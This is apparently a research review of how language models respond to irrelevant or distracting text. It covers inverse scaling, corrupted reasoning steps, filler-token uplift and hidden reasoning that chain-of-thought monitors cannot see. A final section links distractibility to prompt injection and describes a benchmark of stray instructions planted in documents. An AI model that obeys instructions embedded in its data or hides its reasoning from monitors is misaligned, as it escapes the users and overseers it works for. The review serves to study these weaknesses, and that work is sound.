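Researchers were already looking for tasks on which larger models do worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest with a top prize of $100,000, attracted 99 entries. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) report in *Inverse Scaling* that eleven won third prizes and none met the criteria for a higher one. The organisers tested the winning tasks on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute varied by a factor of about 100,000.

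Most of the winning tasks didn't add irrelevant text, but the explanation for four of them also applies to irrelevant text. Each of the four contains an easier task that a model can perform instead of the intended one. For example, a model has to choose what a beagle is *not* a type of, and the options are "dog" and "pigeon". The smallest models perform at chance. Larger ones associate beagles with dogs but don't account for the "not", so they choose "dog" and do worse than chance. A still more capable model should account for the "not" and choose "pigeon".

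Google's PaLM models, with up to 540 billion parameters, often showed the U-shaped curve that such a recovery would produce. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that PaLM's performance followed a U-shaped curve on six of the eleven tasks and improved with size on a seventh. Adding one worked example to the prompt made the curves for the remaining four U-shaped or flat.

The recoveries were often incomplete. McKenzie and colleagues note that on three of the tasks counted as U-shaped, the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on some of the prize tasks but did worse than chance on one that asks for an altered version of a familiar phrase, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy".

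The same stages could occur with distractors like the kiwi remark. A model that can't solve the problem without the remark can't do worse with it. A somewhat better model can do the calculation but may subtract the small kiwis, while a stronger one recognises that their size doesn't matter. The harm would then rise with capability before falling, so a rising trend among small models wouldn't show that the largest models were the most distractible.

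A 2023 study by Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, cited by McKenzie and colleagues, tested distracting text more directly. It examined whether models infer that a member of a category shares the category's properties, for instance that dogs can breathe because animals can. Larger models did worse when distracting sentences intervened. Performance can also improve with scale at first and then get worse, as it did on a prompt-injection task.

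### Corrupted reasoning steps

More recent evidence also suggests the effect of size depends on what is wrong with the text. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly worked solutions to grade-school maths problems and asked them to finish. They corrupted the solutions in five ways, with 100 problems for each. They defined robustness as accuracy with the corrupted solution divided by accuracy with the original one, then estimated how much robustness changed with a tenfold increase in model size.

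| Corruption | Average accuracy, original | Average accuracy, corrupted | Change in robustness per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% | +0.194 |
| Changed units | 94.8% | 86.2% | +0.065 |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | +0.031 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | +0.026 |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 97.8% | 97.4% | +0.006 |

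Wrong calculations reduced accuracy most in small models. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% in Ministral 3B, which has three billion parameters, but only from 99% to 92% in OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Similarly, larger Cerebras-GPT models were much less affected than smaller ones by false statements about the question.

Only the extra steps are task-irrelevant context. Because they did so little harm at any model size, Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that models learn to filter out irrelevant information early. The test was probably too easy to show this. In their example, the solution with extra steps reaches the final answer, that Rachel is 19. The added remarks also mention that she is 19 and that 19 is her favourite number. If the other problems followed the same pattern, the models only had to copy an answer they had already been given.

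Nearly every model was close to 100%, which also left very little room for a trend with size. Ministral 3B had the largest loss, six points. The estimated trends for all five corruptions depend partly on guesswork, because the companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models. Aravindan and Kejriwal assumed 500 billion parameters for the small ones, 1.2 trillion for the medium ones and 2 trillion for the large ones. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, for which they used an estimate of 8 billion.

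### Stability during training

Studies of model size compare finished models, but an early signal would have to appear during training. Zhang and colleagues tested OLMo-3's published checkpoints on 500 questions from MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. They put 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text before each question, made the model start its reply with "Correct Answer:", and measured the probability it assigned to the right letter, which avoided sampling noise.

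Both measures rose gradually with accuracy during pretraining, but the relationship changed at later stages. In midtraining, a shorter phase on more selective data, instability rose sharply and then settled at a lower level while accuracy kept improving. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sudden change in training data may have caused the rise. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good responses, then made answers much less stable but had only a modest effect on accuracy. After that, training on comparisons between better and worse responses increased both accuracy and instability.

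The developers also compared three sets of midtraining data. Each run started from the same checkpoint, which had trained on two trillion tokens. One run used general and question-answering data, another used maths, code and reasoning data, and the third used the balanced mixture they finally chose.

| Model | Accuracy with nothing added | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 after two trillion tokens | 25.4% | 5.0% | 17.7% |
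| + general and question-answering data | 44.9% | 6.5% | 20.0% |
| + maths, code and reasoning data | 43.1% | 5.2% | 16.1% |
| + final mixture | 47.4% | 6.9% | 22.1% |

The general data and the maths data produced similar accuracy, but WTD rose with the general data and fell with the maths data, a difference of 3.9 percentage points. Stability therefore isn't just a by-product of accuracy. The balanced mixture was less stable than either of the others, so stability also doesn't depend in a simple way on how much of each kind of data the model sees.

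The difference is only suggestive, because WTD here averages over just 50 questions and each mixture had a single training run. The developers also selected the data for other purposes, and Zhang and colleagues describe the comparison as observational.

### How much the floor effect explains

Some of the rise in instability may simply come from rising accuracy. If a question has a probability *s* of a correct answer, a small change η in its log-odds changes that probability by about

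η × *s*(1 − *s*)

This is largest when *s* is 50%, so INS should rise as a model improves from a very low score to about 50%, even if its sensitivity stays the same.

A rough calculation suggests that this could explain most of the rise for the final OLMo-3 mixture. If every question had the average probability of a correct answer, an increase in that average from 25.4% to 47.4% would raise *s*(1 − *s*) by about a third. INS rose by 38%. With the general data, the expected and actual increases are both about 30%. With the maths data, the expected increase is similar, but INS rose by only 4%, so that mixture may have made the model less sensitive. Questions vary widely in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide.

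Instability may not depend on knowledge, because the starting checkpoint already had an INS of 5.0% when its score was 25.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This instability appeared before accuracy on this test rose above chance, so it could be an early signal, but it is more simply explained by irrelevant text changing which letter the model preferred. If a guessing model leans towards A without the text and B with it, the probability of the correct answer changes on many questions, even though the model knows none of the answers.

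Accuracy in this experiment is the average probability the model assigns to the correct letter, so it would also rise if the model learned to reply with a letter. Some of the improvement during midtraining could therefore reflect familiarity with the test format rather than more knowledge.

### The effect of post-training

Zhang and colleagues found the same rise after post-training in two other models:

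| Model | Accuracy with nothing added | Change in average (points) | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, base | 72.5% | −1.0 | 3.7% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, post-trained | 73.8% | −4.5 | 6.3% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B, base | 58.5% | −0.5 | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, post-trained | 78.5% | −0.1 | 8.4% | 40.7% |

The floor effect can't explain these increases. Qwen's INS rose by 70% even though its accuracy barely changed. Gemma's INS rose by 25%, but its accuracy moved further from 50%, which by the same rough calculation should have lowered its INS by about 30%.

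Post-training may instead have made the models' probabilities more extreme. Suppose irrelevant text lowers the probability of the right answer from 60% to 40%. If training doubles all the log-odds, the same text lowers it from 69% to 31%, a fall of 38 points instead of 20. INS would rise even though the text changed the model's preferred answer on the same questions as before. Zhang and colleagues don't separate this effect from a real increase in the number of changed answers.

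Liu and Chu's results point the other way. They asked factual questions after a true statement about a different subject, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo. The base models lost much more accuracy than their instruction-tuned versions:

| Model | Base, nothing added | Base, with statement | Instruction-tuned, nothing added | Instruction-tuned, with statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
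| Gemma-2-9B | 57.0% | 7.6% | 80.8% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.4% | 44.7% | 79.2% | 73.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.4% | 54.4% | 80.8% | 81.4% |

The two sets of results probably reflect different failures. Liu and Chu let the models write freely and checked whether the right answer appeared. A base model may continue the text's pattern instead of answering, and Gemma's drop to 7.6% looks more like this than like confusion about geography. Zhang and colleagues prevented that failure by making every model choose a letter.

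Post-training could thus teach a model to answer the user's question despite a nearby distractor, but also make its choice between close options less stable. A developer who measured only one of these effects would misjudge whether post-training had made the model more robust.

### Can early measurements predict later ones?

Measurements of small models can sometimes be used to predict entrainment in larger ones. Kukreja and colleagues fitted their power laws to all the models in each family. The table shows a stricter test based on their figures, in which the same formula is fitted to only the five smallest Cerebras-GPT models, or the four smallest Pythia models, and then used to predict the boost in the largest. It also gives a "no change" forecast, which assumes that the boost stops changing after the largest model in the fit.

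| Context | Cerebras-GPT: power law | Cerebras-GPT: no change | Cerebras-GPT: measured at 13 billion | Pythia: power law | Pythia: no change | Pythia: measured at 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Related statement | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Irrelevant statement | 5.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Random word | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

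In Pythia, the power law is more accurate than the "no change" forecast for every kind of context except irrelevant statements. In Cerebras-GPT, it is more accurate only for related statements, because most of the other changes had already happened by 2.7 billion parameters. So the power law is not reliable even for models less than five times larger than those used to fit it. It also doesn't predict later capability, only later entrainment.

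Trends within a training run can be harder to extrapolate. McKenzie and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks at 15 checkpoints, the last after 400 billion tokens. In one task, the model had to break an alternating pattern of As and Bs. Accuracy fell sharply after about a billion tokens in every model but the smallest, where it fell later. The models were probably learning to continue patterns at that point, in which case their growing failure was a sign of a new ability. On another task, which required the model to repeat a sentence without correcting its mistakes, the largest model got worse, then better, then worse again as training continued.

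The relationship between accuracy and instability in OLMo-3 was also not stable enough to use for forecasting. Extending the pretraining trend would not have predicted the changes in either midtraining or fine-tuning.

Early measurements may also be poor predictors of which questions will be unstable. Zhang and colleagues compared the effect of irrelevant text on each question at different stages of OLMo-3's training, and found that the pattern changed most during midtraining and supervised fine-tuning. In Gemma, the correlation between the effects on the base model and those on the post-trained model was only 0.01, so the base model's most fragile answers would have been almost useless for predicting which answers irrelevant text would change after post-training.

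Overall levels of instability might carry over better. Gemma was less stable than Qwen both before and after post-training. But with only two models, their order would stay the same half the time by chance. A proper test would need many training runs, with instability measured before post-training and compared with an outcome afterwards. The three OLMo-3 mixtures would be a good place to start, since they share a checkpoint and reached similar accuracy, but Zhang and colleagues don't report what happens when the general-data and maths-data versions go through the same post-training.

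## Is gaining from meaningless filler text a sign of new capability?

Some models answer more accurately when meaningless text separates the question from the answer. This filler uplift reflects a real ability, at least in two open models that work on the problem in the filler positions before they answer. But it is a poor early signal of new capability. In one model tracked through training, filler lowered accuracy until near the end of pretraining, and among finished models the gain appears mostly in those that already do well without filler. The gain also depends heavily on the prompt, and in one experiment it persisted when the filler tokens could not attend to the question.

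### Extra room but no extra steps

A language model passes every token through the same fixed number of layers. Filler after the question adds positions where those layers can process the question in parallel, and later positions can use the results. It doesn't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because nothing from the last layer returns to the first. Written reasoning does lengthen it, because the model chooses each token after a full pass and that token then becomes new input. Filler before the question adds no positions where the model can process the question, so a gain that comes from this extra processing should vanish when the filler moves to the front.

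London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that filler tokens increase what a model can compute. They compared models with a fixed number of layers to fixed-depth circuits of logic gates. Each filler token can represent a gate or a wire between gates, and two layers of the model can then carry out one layer of the circuit. The first copies values onto the wires, and the second combines them at the gates. With enough filler, a model that uses low-precision numbers can compute everything in the class AC⁰, which covers fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates whose size grows polynomially with the input. Without filler, it can compute only part of that class, because the input length limits the size of the circuit it can imitate.

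The proof is about what a model could compute with some choice of parameters. It doesn't show that training finds those parameters, or that a few hundred filler tokens are enough to help a particular model. In a small experiment, London and Kanade found that two-layer models given filler learned to tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which models without filler appeared unable to learn.

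### Small models that learned to use dots

Early tests on commercial models mostly found no benefit from filler text. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites 2023 results in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering immediately. One of those tests also covered GPT-4, which improved on some tasks but not others. To find out whether the failures reflected a basic limit of the models' design, Pfau and colleagues trained small models on a problem that suits filler.

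The problem, 3SUM, gives the model a list of short strings of digits and asks whether any three of them add up to zero in every place, counting only the last digit of each sum:

there exist different *i*, *j* and *k* such that *xᵢ* + *xⱼ* + *xₖ* = 0 (mod 10)

For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 in both places. One dot can add 10 and 73 to get 83, and the next layer can then find 27, the string that completes the sum. Other dots can check the other pairs at the same time.

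A four-layer model with 34 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on lists of 12 strings when given dots. Without them it reached 66%, close to guessing, even after five times as many training steps. On lists of six, it could learn the task with or without dots. Pfau and colleagues also froze a trained model's earlier layers and retrained only the last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them, so the model was using results computed at the dots to produce its answer.

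They describe the problems where filler can help in terms of nested quantifiers, the repeated "there exists" in the formula above. A problem with *k* of these over *n* items needs up to *n^k* filler tokens, one for each combination. Filler should not help with problems that need a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, such as checking whether a path connects two points in a large network.

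The models learned to use dots only if half of their training examples included written-out pairwise sums, which taught them a method they could carry out in parallel over the dots. Models trained on dots alone stayed at about 71%, no better than without filler. Training on worked solutions in which each step depended on the previous one also failed in eight of nine runs, and most written explanations have this form. Pfau and colleagues therefore expected large models to pick up the skill only if ordinary text contained enough parallel problems and parallel demonstrations. They also expected adding integers to be too simple for filler to help a large model.

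### Gains in commercial models

Arithmetic is one of the tasks where later models gain most. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tested commercial models on two sets of problems. One has 907 mostly easy competition problems, largely from an American middle-school contest and Hungarian high-school contests. The other has 3,000 generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations each, and the comparison between models used 600 of them.

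The prompt contained ten solved examples and told the model to give only a number. Where the service allowed it, Greenblatt also started the model's reply with "Answer:", which left no room for written reasoning. The filler text counted up from 1. With a count to 300, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0%, and with a count to 100, its score on the arithmetic rose from 46.8% to 58.7%. If the filler had no effect, differences this large would each occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

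One arithmetic problem was (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means dividing and rounding down. A model can work out 77 + 56 = 133 and −35 × 23 = −805 at the same time. Each remaining step depends on the one before, so −805 becomes −27, then 1,836, then −1,901, and the answer is 133 + 1,901 = 2,034. Filler could help with the parallel parts, including the partial products inside each multiplication, but it can't reduce the number of steps that must be done in order. Greenblatt notes that the results are consistent with filler helping only with arithmetic, even in the competition problems.

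Greenblatt's tests on the competition problems suggest that the gain came from the filler itself rather than from the instructions, which told the model that the filler would give it extra space to process the problem. With that explanation but no filler, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, about the same as its baseline. With filler but no explanation, it scored 50.4%, and when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens", it scored 51.1%. The content of the filler made little difference, as rows of dots gave 50% and 300 words of mock Latin gave 51%.

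Greenblatt also tried repeating the question instead of adding filler. Unlike filler, a repeated question is relevant to the task, and it lets the model process every word of the second copy with the whole question already in context.

| Model | Competition: nothing added | Competition: filler | Competition: five copies | Arithmetic: nothing added | Arithmetic: filler | Arithmetic: ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
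| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9% | 20.4% | 20.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 35.5% | 35.3% | 28.3% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6% | 32.7% | 35.8% | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4% | 46.1% | 46.9% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
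| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest exception. It had the highest arithmetic score of any model with nothing added to the prompt, but filler cut that score from 53.2% to 31.8%. A lack of ability can't explain the drop, because the model gained seven points from filler on the competition problems and 15 points from repeated questions on the arithmetic. Ranking the models by filler uplift on arithmetic alone would have put it last.

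### A threshold or a gradual rise?

Greenblatt names Claude Opus 3, from early 2024, as the first model to benefit measurably from filler or repeated questions. The evidence for that model comes only from repeating the question, which raised its score on the competition problems from 19.2% to 21.9% (*p* = 0.016). With about 20 models in the comparison, one result that strong could be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a few months later and improved from 20.9% to 26.1%.

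To compare gains across models of different strength, Greenblatt converted accuracy into a time horizon, the length of problem that a model solves half the time. Length is the number of minutes a strong high-school contestant would need, as estimated by Opus 4.5. Models seem to cross a fairly sharp threshold, after which repeating the question lengthens their time horizon by a roughly constant factor of 1.3. The benefit of filler rises more smoothly with capability and levels off at about the same factor.

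The table partly fits that reading. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B gain more from repeats than from filler, as models would if they had crossed the first threshold but were still on the slope of the second curve. But the threshold doesn't correspond to a particular level of accuracy. GPT-5.1 is more than a year newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has the same baseline of 20.9%, yet repeats don't help it at all. Claude Haiku 4.5 starts higher, at 24.5%, and its gain of about one point could be noise. These are also finished models from several companies, so a jump between two of them doesn't show that the ability appears suddenly during training.

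Across the 17 models that Greenblatt tested with filler, the correlation between a model's baseline on the competition problems and its filler uplift is about 0.85. How well a model answers without written reasoning therefore predicts most of the variation in uplift. Some of the remaining variation reflects real differences between companies' models, but it isn't obvious that these differences are an early sign of anything.

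### The smallest model and the late checkpoints

In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) found almost the opposite pattern in smaller open models. They put spaces, line breaks, dots and other symbols just before the word "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions from MMLU and the science test ARC. The table shows the effect of 64 spaces.

| Model | ARC: no filler | ARC: filler | MMLU: no filler | MMLU: filler |
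|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 53.0% | 40.6% | 43.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.9% | 73.9% | 60.0% | 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 80.3% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92.2% | 92.2% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 95.2% | 95.1% | 82.5% | 82.7% |

The smallest model gained 12.4 percentage points with the best choice of filler symbol and length. Jang and colleagues suggest that filler makes up for a small model's limited capacity. If so, a large gain would be a sign of weakness, and gains should shrink as models improve.

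The second-smallest model, Gemma, got worse, which doesn't fit the pattern. The largest models also had little room to improve on ARC. The multiple-choice format allows a simpler explanation for SmolLM2's gain. The prompt had no solved examples, and the researchers took whichever of the letters A to D had the highest logit. A weak model often favours one letter regardless of the question, so any text that weakens this bias can raise accuracy without helping the model work out the answers. Putting filler before the question would have tested this, but both positions they compared, before and after "Answer:", come after the question. Filler after "Answer:" lowered accuracy sharply, probably because a model that has just read a long run of spaces tends to predict another space.

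The same paper has the most useful evidence on when filler starts to help. Jang and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on ARC with 64 line breaks as filler. Filler lowered accuracy throughout the main stage of pretraining, which covered about five trillion tokens. Accuracy with filler matched accuracy without it only in the middle to late part of a short second stage, then became slightly higher. During instruction tuning, it was about one point higher at every checkpoint, by which time the model already scored above 80% without filler.

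Filler lowered the accuracy of the early checkpoints, which should have gained the most if filler compensated for weakness. The gain appeared only after the model had learned most of what ARC tests, which also counts against using it as a leading signal. The gain is small, about 12 questions out of 1,172, and neighbouring checkpoints are too similar to count as separate confirmations. Although the test covered only one model and one kind of filler, it is better evidence about timing than any comparison of finished models.

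### What the model computes in the filler positions

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model works on the question during the filler. Brauer and colleagues looked inside two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on tasks with a known intermediate result:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54% → 72% | not reported |
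| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| A letter of a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Linked equations | *ab* = 51, *da* = 2*ab* − 21, and so on | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The gain on the letter task shows that filler can help with more than arithmetic, but the benefit is not universal among large models. Qwen 3 480B gained four points on the letter task and none on addition.

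Adding filler changed the models' attention patterns. Without filler, the answer position in a middle layer of DeepSeek V3 directed up to 15.8% of its attention to the question. With filler, it directed 3% to 4% to the question and 13% to 18% to the filler. The filler positions also attended to the question, so information could travel from the question through the filler to the answer.

Brauer and colleagues examined the filler positions with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's output into token scores as if it came from the last layer. In the two-fact task, the first fact appeared in the early filler positions, the second appeared later, and the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

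A number that is readable at the filler positions might still play no part in the answer. To test this, the researchers took two problems that shared the number to add but had different facts, and replaced what the model had stored at the filler positions in one run with what it had stored there in the other. In the one-fact task with 100 dots, the other problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the possible tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. In the two-fact task, swapping only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable produced 93% of the effect of swapping all the filler positions.

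This is strong causal evidence that the filler positions carry working results. It doesn't measure how much of the accuracy gain those results explain, and the swaps often disrupted the model's answer without producing the other problem's answer. In the equation task, they changed the answer 35% of the time, but to the other problem's answer only 6% of the time.

On the equation task, DeepSeek V3 formed the same intermediate values in the same order with and without filler. Without filler, it formed them all in a single pass at the answer position, while with filler it spread them over more positions. Brauer and colleagues conclude that this looks more like the model's ordinary calculation with more room than like a written derivation.

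Greenblatt described filler use as very basic meta-cognition, in which the model decides somewhat flexibly what to compute at each position. Readers objected that a model can do more work in parallel without making such decisions, and Greenblatt agreed that another term would have been better. Later findings about the internals of DeepSeek V3 support the more modest description, that filler lets the model do more parallel work.

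### Gains that don't come from working on the question

Meaningless text can also raise accuracy for reasons other than extra computation on the question. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, put long runs of slashes *before* the question. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems from 72.4% to 75.0%. Putting the slashes at the end of the input cut accuracy to zero, because the model just repeated them.

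In their explanation, the slashes take a small share of the attention, so each word of the question receives

new attention output = λ × old output + a constant shift

where λ is the share of attention left for the original text. The shift is nearly constant because the slashes are all alike. In the first layer, this moves many internal values away from zero, which the researchers think strengthens the model's representation of digits and operators. They then moved those values directly, without adding any text, and the same model scored 73.4%. In Llama 3.1 8B, direct adjustment gave 45.8%, compared with 44.9% for meaningless text and 43.0% for neither.

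These gains amount to between 5 and 14 problems, and the researchers picked the best-performing length for each symbol. Using question marks instead of slashes lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy to 69.6%. The models also wrote out their reasoning, so this isn't the filler uplift that Greenblatt measured. But it does show how text that a model can't use as workspace might still change its answers.

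Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared the two positions in Claude Opus 4.5, using the word "pause" over and over as filler:

| Prompt | Four-digit multiplication | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |
| Filler after the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| Filler after the question, not mentioned in the instructions | 80.8% | 51.7% |

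Filler before the question made a difference of at most 1.6 points, which could be noise. The gain in Opus 4.5 therefore depends on the filler coming after the question, as the extra-computation account predicts.

Because Qwen3-235B's weights are public, Baherwani and colleagues could run a stricter control on it, in which they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything earlier in the prompt, including the question. With no solved examples in the prompt, counting filler raised multiplication accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9% without the block and to 60.7% with it. In another run, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with filler and 48.8% with filler and the block. The blocked positions had no access to the question, so the gain must have come from something other than computation about it there, such as a change in how the answer position distributed its attention or in the distances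 between tokens.

This means that a gain of a few points from filler isn't enough, without further tests, to show that a model is working on the question. It doesn't overturn the findings on DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, where the filler positions demonstrably held intermediate results. Qwen3-235B benefits little from filler, and with ten solved examples, counting filler didn't improve its multiplication. The baseline also differed by about 15 points between those two runs of the same task, several times the gain from filler.

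Whether filler helps or harms can depend on the prompt. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler, each 100 tokens long, on Qwen3-235B's multiplication. With two solved examples in the prompt, 16 kinds helped. With ten examples, 12 did, and with twenty, nine did. The kinds that did the most harm with no examples gave the largest gains with ten. In the newer Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals or fruits cut accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and began writing at length.

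The largest gain the researchers report, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably an artefact of the same kind. The service didn't let them write the start of the model's reply. When they asked the model to produce the filler itself, it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of replies. They discarded those replies, which probably left them with the easier problems.

### Why filler uplift is a late signal

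The evidence best supports reading filler uplift as a sign of ability a model already has. In OLMo-2, the uplift appeared after the model had acquired most of the relevant knowledge, and in Greenblatt's comparison it mostly tracked baseline accuracy. Outsiders were also late to document the effect in the Claude models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet already gained from repeated questions in 2024, well over a year before Greenblatt reported it.

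Gaining from filler is an unreliable sign of new capability. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, filler that consisted of counting raised GLM-4.7's multiplication score by 4.3 points, but the newer and more accurate GLM-5 showed no significant gain on multiplication or arithmetic. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and lost 1.8 on arithmetic. GPT-5.5 already scored 99.8% on arithmetic without filler, so it had almost no room to improve. A small gain can therefore mean that a model can't yet use filler, that it no longer needs filler, or that the prompt doesn't suit the model.

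Training doesn't seem to bring out the ability to benefit from filler easily. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B using reinforcement learning with filler in its examples. The model improved at the task and developed strong preferences among kinds of filler, but gained no lasting advantage from filler. This is consistent with the difficulty Pfau and colleagues had training small models to use filler, but it doesn't explain how the Claude and Gemini models acquired the skill.

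A model's accuracy when forced to answer immediately is a more direct measure of how much it can work out silently than the few points of accuracy it gains from filler. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues (November 2026), *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

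Tests with filler could still help answer the narrower question of when a model starts to use spare positions to work on a problem. The best measure would be accuracy with filler after the question minus accuracy with the same filler before it, because the subtraction removes some of the effects of format and length. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference is 7.3 points on multiplication and 8.3 on arithmetic. None of these studies measured this difference at successive checkpoints, with the task, the solved examples and the kind of filler fixed in advance, to see whether it ever rises before accuracy does.

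## Do models distracted by harmless text also fall for prompt injection?

Models that act on harmless stray instructions may also be easier to hijack, but the link looks weak. Anthropic's Claude models resist both stray instructions and attacks unusually well. OpenAI's GPT models also resist attacks well, yet a recent one acted on most of the harmless instructions it came across. Training may therefore be able to reduce one weakness without reducing the other.

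Distraction and prompt injection both occur when text that a model should treat as data changes what it does. The kiwi error comes from confusion about which facts matter, and contextual entrainment only makes a word more likely to appear. A prompt injection, however, works only if the model understands an instruction and carries it out, which a weak model may be unable to do. An attacker can also try many wordings and needs only one to succeed, so a model that is little affected by accidental text on average could still be vulnerable to injection.

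Harmless text that happens to read like an instruction falls between ordinary distracting text and prompt injection. It tests whether a model follows instructions that appear in its data, but nobody has optimised the wording to make the model comply.

### Stray notes in documents

DistractionIF, the benchmark from Su and colleagues, gives a model a document of about 500 Chinese characters and an instruction to do one of 13 tasks, such as translating the text, polishing it or extracting names and dates. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the documents and included three stray remarks in each from a list of about 40. A remark might mention a preferred format, word limit or tone.

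The instruction appears in the same message as the document, in a later message, or in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. GPT-4o then judges the response on five pass-or-fail criteria: whether it carries out the task, whether it ignores each of the three remarks, and whether it uses the right format. A response passes only if it meets all five.

Without written reasoning, Qwen3's average pass rate fell from 65.97% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. To investigate why, Su and colleagues compared how predictable each model found two responses to the same prompt. One was a correct response from Gemini 3 Pro. The other was a distracted response from Qwen3-235B, taken from 131 of its worst failures. They measured predictability by perplexity, which for a response of *N* tokens is

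perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gives to token *i*. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. Their robustness margin is the perplexity of the distracted response divided by that of the correct one, so a high margin means the model finds the distracted response relatively implausible.

| Qwen3 model | Perplexity of correct response | Perplexity of distracted response | Margin |
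|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| 1.7B | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| 4B | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| 8B | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| 14B | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| 32B | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

Su and colleagues conclude that larger models increasingly treat the stray remarks as valid instructions. However, the distracted responses all came from a Qwen3 model and the correct ones from a Google model, so the margin could reflect which model wrote a response as well as whether the response was distracted. Larger Qwen3 models may just be better at predicting text from the largest Qwen3 model. Using correct and distracted responses from the same model would give a cleaner comparison.

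Su and colleagues reduced the problem with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new examples, rewarding each response by the fraction of the five criteria it met. The model's pass rate rose from 54.0% to 66.0% when the instruction and document shared a message, from 63.4% to 66.3% when the instruction came later, and from 60.0% to 75.5% when it was in the system prompt. Scores on two general tests of instruction-following also rose slightly, so the gains did not come from a general drop in instruction-following.

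The margin rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. The trained model's average pass rate was 69%, higher than that of the 0.6B model, which had a margin of 2.24. So the margin can't be the main thing that determines how often a model passes.

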